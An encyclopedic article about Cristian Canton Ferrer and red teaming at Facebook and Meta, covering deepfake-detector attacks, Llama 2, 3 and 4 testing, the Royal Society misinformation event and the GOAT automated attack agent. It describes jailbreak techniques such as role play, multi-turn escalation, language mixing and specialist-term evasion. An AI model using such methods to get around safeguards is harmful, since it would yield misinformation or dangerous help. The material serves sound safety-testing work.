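# Cristian Canton Ferrer and the red teaming of Meta's Llama models

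## Cristian Canton Ferrer and Facebook's AI red team before Llama

Cristian Canton Ferrer, whom some sources call Cristian Canton, is a computer vision researcher from Terrassa, near Barcelona. He headed Responsible AI at Meta, Facebook's parent company. In June 2025 the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing center, announced that he would join as associate director.

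Part of his work at the company was red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can find and reduce the failures. Meta red teams its Llama models before release. Llama is a family of large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. The 2023 paper on Llama 2 names Canton Ferrer as one of the organizers of the model's internal red team. He had already led a red team at Facebook, as Meta was called until October 2021. That team attacked a different kind of AI, mostly the automatic filters that look for prohibited posts.

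### Career

Canton Ferrer earned his doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, at the Technical University of Catalonia. According to the biography in Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, he worked on visual effects for film at Vicon in Oxford from 2009 to 2012, then at Microsoft Research in Redmond and Cambridge until 2016. He then led the computer vision team in Facebook's Community Integrity division, which dealt with harmful content, misinformation and manipulated media.

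The most detailed chronology of his years at Facebook comes from his next employer, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. According to its press release *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025), he started in Community Integrity in 2016, created an AI Red Team in 2020 and led Responsible AI from 2021. A press release introducing a new executive is a reasonable source for job titles but a weaker one for dates and superlatives, and the 2020 date is wrong.

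Several biographies call Canton Ferrer the head of Facebook's Responsible AI team, but they don't give a starting year. Facebook (2021) described the team in June of that year as a cross-disciplinary group inside its AI organization that worked on fairness, impact assessments and model documentation. RSA Conference's *Cristian Canton* lists him as both "Director, Responsible AI" and "Engineering Head of Responsible AI", and the second title could mean a narrower job than the first. Unimore's *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, a biography written for a keynote on deepfakes, says his role had recently expanded to cover all of Responsible AI's work on generative AI.

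He succeeded Josep M. Martorell at the BSC. In the Catalan newspaper Ara's interview *Cristian Canton*, he said he wanted to turn the BSC into an AI center because its AI work was scattered across research areas. He still held the post in May 2026, according to El Periódico's *El superordenador de Barcelona lanza el primer laboratorio integrado de arte* (2026).

### Red teaming, and what changes when the target is a chatbot

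Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) traced the term "red team" to military simulations at the US Department of Defense in the 1960s. The term then spread to computer security, where employees attack their own company's systems to find flaws before an outsider does. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, also traces the red teaming of generative AI to cybersecurity and military practice.

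In *Abuses and misuses of AI*, an undated slide deck from his time as manager of the AI Red Team, Canton Ferrer traced red teaming back to the devil's advocate of the Catholic Church and the "10th man rule", which he linked to the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Under that rule, when nine people in a group agree, the tenth has to argue the opposite. He took from both the idea of a loyal opponent, somebody inside the organization whose job is to disagree with it.

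His slides also include a harmless example of an attack on a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The example comes from a well-known 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. A classifier labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a researcher adds a layer of carefully computed noise, too faint for a person to notice, the classifier labels the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It is easy to tell that the attack worked, because the picture still shows a panda.

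A chatbot has no such list of labels. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to discuss only garden tools, and a tester gets it to review westerns by asking it to play a film critic. The attack is in ordinary language, and someone has to read the answer and judge whether it broke the rule. Microsoft explained in guidance for security professionals in August 2023 that a generative system can answer the same input differently each time, so a prompt that fails at first may succeed later. Microsoft's testers also pose as ordinary users, because a chatbot can produce harmful content for people who never meant to provoke it. All this makes results harder to compare, because a count of failures depends on who judged the answers and how long the testers kept trying.

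Testers classify a chatbot prompt by its risk category and its attack vector. The risk category is the prompt's harmful subject, such as criminal planning or unqualified medical advice. The attack vector is the way the tester presents it, for instance through role play, misspelling or a long dialogue. The film critic is an example of role play. An answer that breaks the developer's safety guidelines is called a violating response. Prompts in the same risk category can produce many violating responses with one attack vector and none with another.

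Once testers have found violating responses, the developer can train the model to avoid them. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected examples to change its behavior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Meta publishes Llama with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. Meta cannot recall the copies, and a user can fine-tune the model again and weaken the safety training. Testing before release therefore matters more than it would for a model that stays on the company's own servers.

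### What the AI Red Team tested

Facebook's AI Red Team worked on classifiers. Facebook wrote in June 2021 that the team worked with product teams to test how well the company's "AI-powered integrity systems", its automatic filters for harmful content, withstood adversaries. The team's product manager, Stefan Hermanek, was responsible for identifying, quantifying and improving the systems' robustness, according to his RSA Conference biography.

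The slides give the best view of how Canton Ferrer thought the work should go. The team first maps the company's risks and ranks the feasible attacks. It imagines worst cases, gathers experts on every part of the system concerned, and then has to convince the people responsible for that system that the worst case deserves their attention. Building the defenses was, in his scheme, a job for somebody else, the "blue team". For the ranking he used a formula common in risk management:

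AI risk = severity × likelihood

Severity covered money, leaked data, reputation, harm to people, and the time and cost of a repair. Likelihood covered how easily an attacker could discover the weakness, what the attack would cost, and how much motive anyone had. He gave no scale for either factor, so the formula is better read as a way to organize a discussion than as a measurement.

He also separated abuse of AI from misuse. Abuse means forcing a system to make a mistake, as with the panda. The slides include a real case in which a classifier labeled an image objectionable with 99% confidence, then labeled another version of it safe with 95% confidence. In misuse, the system works as intended but a person uses it for a harmful purpose, such as generating a face for a fake account's profile. The distinction only partly applies to chatbots, because a tester often does both at once, tricking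 the model into a mistake to get text that somebody could use to do harm.

Deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's, became the team's best-documented subject. Canton Ferrer described sessions for testing deepfake detectors, which he called "risk-a-thons". Participants tried manipulation methods that were new to the detector, added noise, and covered parts of the face. They also tested its fairness as well as its security by looking for groups of people on whom it failed, such as those with burns or vitiligo.

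The team's largest public project was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, an open competition to build deepfake detectors. Facebook's chief technology officer wrote in a 2020 Facebook post that the idea came from a meeting with the AI Red Team, "the team charged with thinking like the bad guys". People at the meeting complained that attackers were drawing on published research on making deepfakes, while few researchers worked on detecting them. Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019) named Canton Ferrer as the research manager who led the project at the company and Irina Kofman as the director who managed the program.

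He and four colleagues had by then published a sample of the data. Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, released 5,214 videos, made with paid actors who had consented to the face swaps. They kept the details of the two swapping methods from the participants, since a real attacker would not announce his methods either. They also proposed a way to score detectors that takes account of how rare deepfakes are. Ordinary precision is the share of flagged videos that really are fake. In a test set full of fakes it looks far better than it would on a social network, where nearly every video is genuine. So they weighted the false alarms:

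wP = TP / (TP + α·FP)

Here TP is the number of fakes that the detector correctly flags, and FP is the number of genuine videos that it flags by mistake. The factor α is the ratio of genuine videos to fakes on the platform, divided by the same ratio in the test set. One existing detector had an ordinary precision of 93% and caught 8.4% of the fakes. With α set to 100, its weighted precision is about 12%, so roughly seven of every eight videos it flagged would be genuine. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that a realistic α might be as high as 40 million, but the preview set had too few genuine videos to give a stable score at that level.

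The competition ran from December 2019 to March 2020 and drew 2,114 participants, who submitted 35,109 models. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model was 82.56% accurate on the public test set. The organizers then tested the entries on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen, some collected from the internet and some altered in new ways. The winning model was 65.18% accurate on these videos. It had ranked fourth on the public test set, and the models that finished second to fifth had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. Public test scores were a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar videos, and the company called deepfake detection "still very much an unsolved problem".

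Facebook then asked outside groups to attack the winning detectors before it helped publish their code. Groups at the University of Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich looked for ways to trigger false positives and false negatives. Later that year, Neekhara, Dolhansky, Canton Ferrer and colleagues (2020) reported in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* that an attacker could easily bypass the winning detectors even without full knowledge of them.

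The team also shared its tools and methods. In May 2021 Facebook hosted the "AI Red Table", a virtual meeting led by Hermanek where people from several companies compared how they tested AI. In June it released AugLy, a software library that alters images, sound, text and video. Facebook presented AugLy as a way to make models more robust. Its author, Joanna Bitton, describes it more bluntly in InfoconDB's *Joanna Bitton*, as a way "to bypass classifiers and perform other attacks". Both descriptions are fair, since the same altered picture can test a filter or train it. Bitton was an original member of the AI Red Team and later joined Meta's trust and safety group for generative AI, so at least one person besides Canton Ferrer brought this experience to the newer systems.

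### Whether it was the "industry's first AI Red Team"

The BSC's press release credits Canton Ferrer with creating "the industry's first AI Red Team" in 2020. That year cannot be right, because Dolhansky, Canton Ferrer and their colleagues signed their October 2019 paper as "AI Red Team, Facebook AI". The chief technology officer's account suggests an even earlier date. He said he met with the team "last Spring", which must mean the spring of 2019, because the company announced the resulting challenge on September 5, 2019.

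Even the earlier date does not make Facebook first. Microsoft dates its AI red team to 2018 in its August 2023 guidance and in Microsoft (2025), and the team's founder gave the same year in a column for SC Media. These statements all come from Microsoft or its staff, so they are not independent of one another, and they were all made at least five years after the fact. Tech Brew, whose reporter spoke to a member of the Microsoft team in 2022, wrote only that Microsoft, Meta and Google had set up such teams "since 2019". Without Microsoft's dating, it is unclear whether Facebook or Microsoft was first.

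The BSC's claim is probably false, and Canton Ferrer's team is better described as one of the first at a large technology company. The BSC offered no definition or evidence. A narrower definition might make the claim true if Microsoft's group had tested only conventional software security, but Microsoft describes the 2018 team as interdisciplinary experts "dedicated to thinking like attackers and probing AI systems for failures", which is close to how Facebook's chief technology officer described his team.

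Canton Ferrer's membership of the AI Red Team by October 2019 and his leadership of it in 2020 are well supported. The chief technology officer wrote in 2020 that Canton Ferrer "leads" the team, and Canton Ferrer's own slides give his title as research manager there. The RSA Conference biography says only that he "previously supported the Meta AI Red Team", but "supported" probably means "managed", since the Unimore biography calls him the head of Responsible AI and says in the same sentence that he "supports multiple organizations" within it. He plausibly founded the team too, but only the BSC says so.

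## Canton Ferrer's public account of Llama 2's red teaming, and the Royal Society test of October 2023

In the months after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Canton Ferrer commented on its safety in a Forbes interview, a lecture in Italy and a statement about an outside test in London. He said little about how Meta's own testers had worked before the release. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which he co-authored, describes their work much more fully, but his own remarks are better evidence of what he thought the testing was for.

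### The Forbes interview and the ELLIS lecture

Shrivastava (2023) interviewed the heads of the AI red teams at Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Meta for the Forbes article *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI*. Canton Ferrer told her that a model that refuses everything is "super safe but it's useless", and that a more useful model has more chances to give an unsafe answer. A model that refused everything would score zero on γ, the Llama 2 paper's red teaming measure of successful attacks per tester-hour, so a low γ is a good result only if the model still answers ordinary questions.

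He also gave Shrivastava the team's motto, "The more you sweat in training, the less you bleed in battle." The motto suits Meta because the company can't recall its models after release. Shrivastava writes that roughly 350 people tested Llama 2, including an internal team of about 20 employees. She also writes that Meta hired the testers in July 2023, but that is more likely the date of the paper than of the testing. She dates the AI Red Team's founding to 2019.

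The lecture followed on September 19, 2023, at a summer school in Modena run by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, for its doctoral students, postdocs and fellows. Canton Ferrer spoke at the school's social evening in the gallery of a ceramics company. Modena ELLIS Unit's *Social Event at Florim Gallery* lists his keynote at 18:30 and the next item at 19:00, so he had at most half an hour to cover Llama 2.

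Most of Canton Ferrer's slides, *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*, condense the paper. They cover the two trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, the exclusion of Meta's user data and of some sites full of personal information, and the roughly 27,000 examples that Meta collected for the first round of fine-tuning. According to the slides, Meta did no further filtering because it wanted developers to be able to use Llama 2 for tasks such as recognizing hate speech, and because heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. That choice left more of the safety work to the later stages. In RLHF, Meta trained two reward models (programs that score the model's answers), one for helpfulness and one for safety. This was its response to the trade-off Canton Ferrer had described to Forbes.

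Canton Ferrer devotes a single slide to red teaming. He first argues that a developer can't identify the risks of an LLM just by studying how people use it after release, because LLMs can do so many things and learn from such varied data. He took that sentence almost word for word from the paper. His point about "long tails", the rare failures that can do serious harm even though few prompts cause them, is also in the paper. The remaining entries are headings for a taxonomy of risks, an evaluation protocol and a way to measure whether red teaming improves the model, all of which the paper describes.

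His main addition is that benchmarks "do not tell the whole story!" The paper says more mildly that close reading of answers can find patterns that good scores hide. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, so it can miss rare failures. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a dangerous answer, a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, while a million similar prompts from users would trigger it about 100 times. Red teamers improve the odds by looking for such prompts on purpose, but they can miss some too. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Forbes that nobody can call a computer system secure, only report that "we tried and we can't break it".

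The slide also includes the question "what is red teaming?" without an answer. Canton Ferrer presumably answered it aloud, but neither the program nor the school's main page, Modena ELLIS Unit's *ELLIS Summer School on Large-Scale AI for Research and Industry*, mentions a recording. The available record of the lecture confirms that he publicly defended the paper's reasons for red teaming, but it adds no detail about the tests or his own work on them.

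He said less on the subject later. In June 2025 he told Ara that European regulation would make "responsible and inclusive AI" possible and that doing things properly sometimes mattered more than winning a race, but he did not mention red teaming or Llama. Meta's core AI Red Team gave a longer public account of its methods in *Taming the Beast*, a 2024 DEF CON talk about Llama 3.

### The Royal Society test

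Outsiders had already attacked Llama 2 in August 2023, when more than 2,000 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas tested models from eight companies. According to Shrivastava, they found about 2,700 flaws in nearly 17,000 conversations. The companies had agreed to take part on condition that the hackers wouldn't know which model they were attacking. The published totals combine all eight models, so they don't show how Llama 2 performed.

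The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a red teaming event in London on October 25, 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. It ran the event with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that audits AI systems. Participants tried to get scientific misinformation out of Llama 2, the only model used. Time magazine described them as "around 40 experts in climate science and disease". *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, the report the organizers issued in May 2024, describes them as 40 postgraduate students in health and climate sciences. The students had not been screened for experience with LLMs or trained to attack one, so many of them may have been beginners at red teaming.

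Each participant played two of four roles, one per session. A "Good Samaritan" spreads false information while meaning well. A "profiteer" wants to make money from it, an "attention hacker" enjoys causing disruption, and a "coordinated influence operator" runs a campaign to advance an agenda. Humane Intelligence supplied a platform with increasingly difficult challenges for each role. A Good Samaritan might ask for a summary of a disputed topic, and a profiteer might try to get a persuasive case for an unproven product.

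Nine scientists advised on the challenges. They recommended subjects with plenty of data that the public understands poorly or scientists still disagree about. One suggested comparing a conspiracy theory the model would know from its training data with one it had to invent. Participants submitted their conversations, and staff from the two organizations graded them quickly with a simplified set of criteria.

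The safety training worked well on familiar subjects. Llama 2 generally refused to produce common falsehoods about COVID-19 or to deny climate change, and it usually blocked discriminatory text. One participant asked it to impersonate a well-known commentator with false beliefs about COVID-19 and tried to dictate the opening words of the answer. The model refused and recommended reliable medical sources.

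The model did much worse on less familiar subjects. When a "profiteer" asked for an advertisement, it wrote one for an imaginary oil-based fuel that did no environmental damage, and made up statistics to support it. Bethan Cracknell Daniels, a dengue specialist at Imperial College London, told Time that she got it to write a campaign urging parents to give all children the dengue vaccine, which doctors don't recommend for people who have never had the disease. The model also fabricated safety data for the campaign. Several participants got past the safeguards by using a specialist term instead of the everyday one. This suggests the model was responding partly to familiar words rather than to the request's meaning, a weakness that testers without scientific training could easily miss.

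A participant in the Good Samaritan role asked about long COVID, without trying to trick the model, and it falsely replied that there was "no such thing". It began this answer with the same phrase it had used to refuse the impersonation, "As a responsible and ethical AI language model". The participant blamed controversy in the training data, while the organizers suspected that the model made the error because the term "long COVID" covers several illnesses. The shared wording suggests another possibility, that safety training may have taught the model to sound cautious even when it had the facts wrong. One example can't settle the matter, but a reader who trusted that tone would be worse off than one who got a plain refusal.

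Some of the other failures are debatable. One participant got the model to write, in the voice of a Swedish epidemiologist, that Britain's ethnic minorities had suffered worse outcomes from COVID-19. The participant objected that the answer could create divisions, but the model had attributed the difference partly to inequalities in health care, which an epidemiologist could reasonably write.

The organizers received more than 260 submissions from about two hours of work and found apparent misinformation in most of them. That result was almost guaranteed, because the challenges told participants to submit a conversation once the model had produced the false or misleading content. The organizers published no count of all the attempts, so nobody can work out how often attempts failed. Jonathan Morgan, a nuclear engineering specialist who got the model to write false news about rabid dogs near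 a power station, told Time that with a targeted agenda it was "very easy" to make such models say anything. The refusals on COVID-19 and climate change show that he was exaggerating.

The organizers recommended including scientists in future tests and warned that the model might do worse in a live emergency, when experts have not yet agreed on the facts. They acknowledged that their volunteers all lived in the London area, that the event didn't represent people who use LLMs in other languages, and that they had tested only one model. After the event, participants felt more able to generate misinformation but less worried about its spread in their own fields. The organizers took the first result as a sign that malicious use may be easy to learn, but the reported confidence of 40 people is weak evidence for that.

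### Why the result cannot be compared with γ

Forty people working for two hours make 80 tester-hours, so their 260 submissions come to 3.25 per tester-hour. If each submission counted as a successful attack, that would be a γ of 3.25. Meta reported a γ of 0.45 for the smallest model of Llama 2-Chat, the version of Llama 2 tuned for conversation, after several rounds of testing and retraining, so the Royal Society's volunteers would seem to have broken Llama 2 about seven times as often as Meta's testers did.

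The two rates count different things. γ counts single prompts that cause a violating response, while the 260 submissions were conversations that could each contain many prompts. The submissions also included some refusals. The organizers graded for misinformation, not for breaches of Meta's safety guidelines. For example, the model told one participant that hydrogen isn't explosive under normal conditions. This is false and dangerous, but a wrong answer about heating doesn't necessarily break a rule against helping with harmful requests.

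The testers and their aims also differed. Meta's testers covered many risk categories and returned to the model as it changed, so Meta could use γ to track the effect of the training. The London event was a single session on one kind of harm, and the organizers didn't say which size of Llama 2 they used. The event's results are better read as a list of weaknesses that remained in the released model after Meta's testing.

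### Can an open community fix an open model?

Meta took part in the event, sent an observer and said it would use the findings to strengthen its safeguards. In a statement to Time, Canton Ferrer said Meta's responsible approach continued "long after" the release of Llama 2. He argued that because the model was open, its flaws could be "continuously identified and mitigated in a transparent way by an open community".

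The claim about identifying flaws is well founded, since outsiders can test the models without asking Meta and were still doing so years later. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes how the security firm Dreadnode used an AI agent to run 674 attacks in about three hours on Llama Scout, which Meta had released in April 2025. The firm reported that 85% of the attacks succeeded, as judged by another LLM.

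The same case shows that people in an open community can publish a flaw before the developer has had a chance to fix it. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the paper's authors, told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publishing, although the paper reproduced harmful answers in full. He also had not checked whether later versions of the model resisted the attacks.

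Even when Meta responds, the fix may not reach the copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT for all its users at once, but Meta has to publish a new version and hope that people switch to it. If Meta corrects the answer about long COVID, a health charity that runs Llama 2 has good reason to install the better model, but somebody running a disinformation campaign can keep the old one, along with every attack that works on it. Canton Ferrer's argument is therefore persuasive for accidental harm but weak for deliberate harm. *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (del Castillo, 2026) has since reported his view that the real risk of AI lies in misuse by people with bad intentions.

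Time reported a broader version of the objection from AI safety advocates, who said that a publicly released model is easier to abuse than one its developer controls. Meta replied that openness would let the "wisdom of crowds" make AI safer over time. When it released Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta added that open models keep power from concentrating in a few hands and that it believed they would "lead to more safe AI outcomes across society". Meta could be right about society as a whole even if many old copies never improve, because researchers and defenders use open models too. But this is a prediction about the overall effect, and it doesn't resolve the problem of the old copies.

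An attacker also does not have to rely on flaws that Meta's testers missed. *LLM-Guardian v3.0* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog Un informático en el lado del mal, reports that Microsoft researchers showed on 15 models, including a version of Llama 3.1, that safety training can be removed altogether. Testing a model's answers does not measure this risk.

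## Red teaming of Code Llama, Llama 3 and Llama 4

After Llama 2, Canton Ferrer's public credits for red teaming became less specific. He was one of five red team leads for Code Llama in August 2023. In July 2024, Meta named him as a core contributor to Llama 3 without giving his role. In October 2024, he co-wrote a paper on automated red teaming, a method Meta later said it had used on Llama 4.

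### Code Llama

Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes three red teaming exercises with 25 Meta employees, including specialists in malware, responsible AI and offensive security (attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses). Some of them had already tested Llama 2-Chat.

The testers paid particular attention to "dual intent" prompts, which ask for code that has both harmless and malicious uses. The model refused to help write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but it would write a script to encrypt the files in a user's home directory. People who want to protect their own files need the same script, so a model that refused to write it would be less useful to honest programmers.

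Standard benchmarks could not have found this problem. After Meta tuned the 34-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, its share of toxic answers on ToxiGen fell from 17.6% to zero, but ToxiGen tests for hateful language about minority groups, not malicious code.

Some of the malware and security specialists doubted that the risk was serious. One pointed out that malware is already easy to find online and that writing the code is rarely what holds an attacker back. Another thought the danger was that unskilled attackers could use a model to improve a script step by step.

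Rozière and colleagues also compared Code Llama with ChatGPT. They gave both models the red team's prompts for malicious code and scored the answers with Llama 2's safety reward model. Code Llama's answers tended to score higher, and the paper concludes that Code Llama is safer than ChatGPT, but the evidence is too weak to support that. Code Llama had inherited training examples that Meta selected with a reward model, so a reward model from the same family probably gave higher scores to the kind of answer Code Llama had learned to give. The paper reports neither the number of successful attacks nor an equivalent of γ.

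The testers also looked for false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request, and found a few. In one, the model refused to answer a question about how to "kill a process", a common programming term for stopping a program. Rewording the question solved the problem.

Canton Ferrer co-authored the paper, and its list of contributions names him as one of five red team leads. He, Joanna Bitton and Ivan Evtimov are listed under "RAI", for Responsible AI. The other two, Manish Bhatt and Aaron Grattafiori, came from security teams. The names are in alphabetical order, so the list does not show how the five divided the work or whether one of them was in charge.

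### The breakup of the Responsible AI team

In November 2023, three months after the release of Code Llama, the press reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team and moving most of its members to generative AI. The red teaming continued, and the DEF CON program for August 2024 lists Bitton and Evtimov in a group called GenAI Trust & Safety, along with Maya Pavlova, who had worked on Responsible AI's tools for testing fairness. Grattafiori, who had led Meta's conventional security red team for more than six years, was by then an AI red teaming lead.

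At least three people moved from Responsible AI to the generative AI organization and kept testing models there. The move may have made it easier to get their findings into training. It also put them closer to the people who wanted to release the models, which could make it harder to object. It is less clear what happened to Canton Ferrer's own position, but his later credits show that he kept working on Llama.

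### How Meta tested Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) describes a red team of experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning, responsible AI and harmful content. Specialists who knew the problems of particular countries tested the model in other languages, and outside experts helped in the most dangerous subject areas. The paper does not give the team's size or name its members. Canton Ferrer is on the list of core contributors, which means he worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project. The list covers every part of the work, so it is not evidence that he led the red team.

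The team had much more to test in Llama 3 than in Llama 2. Llama 3 supported eight languages and could read long documents and use tools such as web search. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had looked for harmful answers only in English, although some of their prompts were in other languages.

Long conversations produced more harmful answers than single prompts. Testers could start with a nearly harmless request and escalate gradually. Once the model had given one violating response, it often had trouble returning to safe ones. Role play and hypothetical scenarios also worked, especially in combination. Several of these attacks succeeded against successive versions of the model during development.

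Mixing languages in one conversation also made violations more likely. Safety training was weaker in languages with little training data, but the answers were weaker too, which the team thought limited their value to an attacker. When the model misunderstood slang, its answer could look harmful at first, and a tester who didn't know the language well might have counted it as a successful attack.

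When testing tool use, the team found that early versions sometimes carried out a harmful search if the request combined it with harmless ones. The model might also run a harmful search and only then refuse to discuss the results, so a reader who saw only the final answer would have missed the failure.

Meta used these findings to improve its training data and its internal benchmarks, which had more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. The benchmarks measured two things:

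- **Violation rate:** how often the model gave a violating response.
- **False refusal rate:** how often it refused a harmless request. One test prompt asked how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend.

The trade-off that Canton Ferrer had described to Forbes appears in Meta's results for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. In English, the filter cut Llama 3's violations by 86% but roughly doubled its false refusals.

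Meta reported that Llama 3's largest model compared well with its competitors on both measures. Outsiders can't check this, because the prompts are private and Meta did not name the competitors. The figures also can't be compared with γ, because a violation rate comes from a fixed set of prompts.

### Whether Llama 3 helped attackers

Meta also ran "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as web search. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which Canton Ferrer did not co-author, gives the fullest account of the study on cyberattacks.

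The volunteers were 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated break-in using only the internet for help, then an hour on another of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B, the largest model. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long they took.

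| Group | Phases completed with the model | Time saved per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s |

The results varied so much from person to person that neither change in success was statistically significant. One expert was glad to learn that "the AI is as bad as I am" at the challenges. No novice finished all the phases of either challenge.

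Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. But everyone used the model in the second hour, so the novices may have improved partly through practice. The order may also have hidden a benefit, since some volunteers were running late for meetings by then. Others let the model finish long answers for the sake of the observers. Giving half the volunteers the model first would have helped separate its effect from practice. The researchers acknowledged that they could detect only large effects, so the study is good evidence against a dramatic benefit but not against a modest one.

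Meta also tested whether the models could carry out cyberattacks on their own. In simulated ransomware attacks, Llama 3 70B and 405B found open entry points on the target machine but never broke in. Wan and colleagues did not try more elaborate prompting or extra software around the model, and they warned that a skilled attacker might do better.

In a test of personalized phishing (messages that trick a particular person into a security mistake), Llama 3 70B succeeded in 24% of attempts and Llama 3 405B in 14%. The 70B model also played the victim and judged the results. The researchers compared some of the automated persuasiveness scores with those of four human graders and found close agreement. This supports the automated scoring, but it doesn't show that the messages would have fooled a real person.

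The study of chemical and biological weapons was better designed. Teams of two, with either no formal training or a moderate amount, spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. The control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, hundreds of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the likelihood of success.

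Meta found no significant improvement with Llama 3, either overall or in any subgroup it reported, and judged the risk of release to be low. The study had a separate control group, so practice could not distort the result as it could in the cyberattack study. However, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not report the number of teams or their scores. Meta says it calculated in advance that the sample was large enough, but without those numbers nobody else can tell how big an effect the study might have missed. The teams only wrote plans, so the study did not test whether the model would help someone in a laboratory.

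### The DEF CON talk

Pavlova, Evtimov, Bitton and Grattafiori presented the team's work in a 45-minute talk at DEF CON on August 9, 2024. Canton Ferrer did not present. The program calls the speakers "the core AI Red Team at Meta" and describes Evtimov as the technical lead for red teaming both Llama 3 and Code Llama. This credit is more specific than any Canton Ferrer has for Llama 3, and it suggests that Evtimov ran much of the daily work.

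According to the program, the talk covered the team's methods for finding new risks, the lessons it could and couldn't take from conventional security, and the difficulty of measuring the results. The speakers also planned to present a new way of using AI agents to attack a model over several turns. Two months later, a paper on such a system listed all four among its authors.

### Automated red teaming with GOAT

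*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, a program that converses with a model and tries to make it misbehave. Canton Ferrer is the eighth of ten authors. The paper lists Pavlova and Erik Brinkman as joint first authors and Evtimov and Grattafiori as joint advisers, but it does not describe Canton Ferrer's contribution.

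GOAT uses one LLM to attack another. The attacker is a model that Meta trained to be helpful whether or not a request is safe, because an ordinary chatbot might refuse to write the attacks. It receives a harmful goal and descriptions of seven known techniques, such as role play and hiding a request among harmless ones. Before each message, it writes down what the target has just done, how close the attack is to the goal and which technique to try next. The target sees only the message. The conversation lasts at most five turns, after which a third LLM judges whether any of the target's answers was unsafe.

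The goals came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests. The researchers ran several conversations for each goal and reported ASR@k, the share of goals for which at least one of k conversations succeeded. With ten conversations per goal, GOAT succeeded on 97% of the goals against the smallest Llama 3.1 model, 88% against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 85% against the smallest Llama 2-Chat. On every model tested, it did better than Crescendo, an earlier automated attack that gradually escalates a conversation.

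The high figures depend partly on the number of attempts. If each conversation about a goal has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 97%. A persistent attacker needs only one success, so ASR@10 is a fair measure of the danger from such an attacker, but it overstates how often a single conversation goes wrong.

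Repetition also makes a false success more likely. Ten conversations of five turns produce 50 answers, and one "unsafe" verdict is enough to count the goal as achieved. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, and its errors were independent, it would report a false success for about 39% of the goals where the target gave only harmless answers. The real error rate may be lower, and the errors are unlikely to be independent, but a success rate near 100% is weak evidence unless somebody has checked the judge. The comparison with Crescendo is more reliable, because the researchers used the same judge, attacking model and turn limit for both methods.

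The results don't show that Llama 2 was safer than Llama 3.1 either. Llama 2 could hold much less text in a conversation, and an attack that ran out of room failed unless an earlier answer had been unsafe. Pavlova and colleagues did not measure false refusals, so Llama 2 may also have scored better by refusing more requests of all kinds. They said they had not set out to compare models comprehensively.

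GOAT's main benefit is that it can repeat known attacks with little effort each time developers change a model. Pavlova and colleagues wanted it to cover familiar risks so that human testers could look for new ones. It also writes in plain language over several turns, as ordinary users do, whereas many automated attacks search for a single prompt that works. Adding a technique requires only a written description, so every later test can include attacks that people discover.

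The published version of GOAT can only combine techniques that people have described to it, to pursue goals that people have chosen. The paper leaves tools and non-text media for future work, although the Llama 3 team had already found failures in tool use. The judge is also a limitation, because an LLM without specialist knowledge could easily have rated the dengue vaccine campaign from the Royal Society event as safe.

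### Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, a few months before Canton Ferrer moved to Barcelona. Meta said in its announcement that it had used GOAT to imitate attackers of medium skill, which let its human experts concentrate on newer kinds of attack. Pavlova and colleagues had proposed this division of labor.

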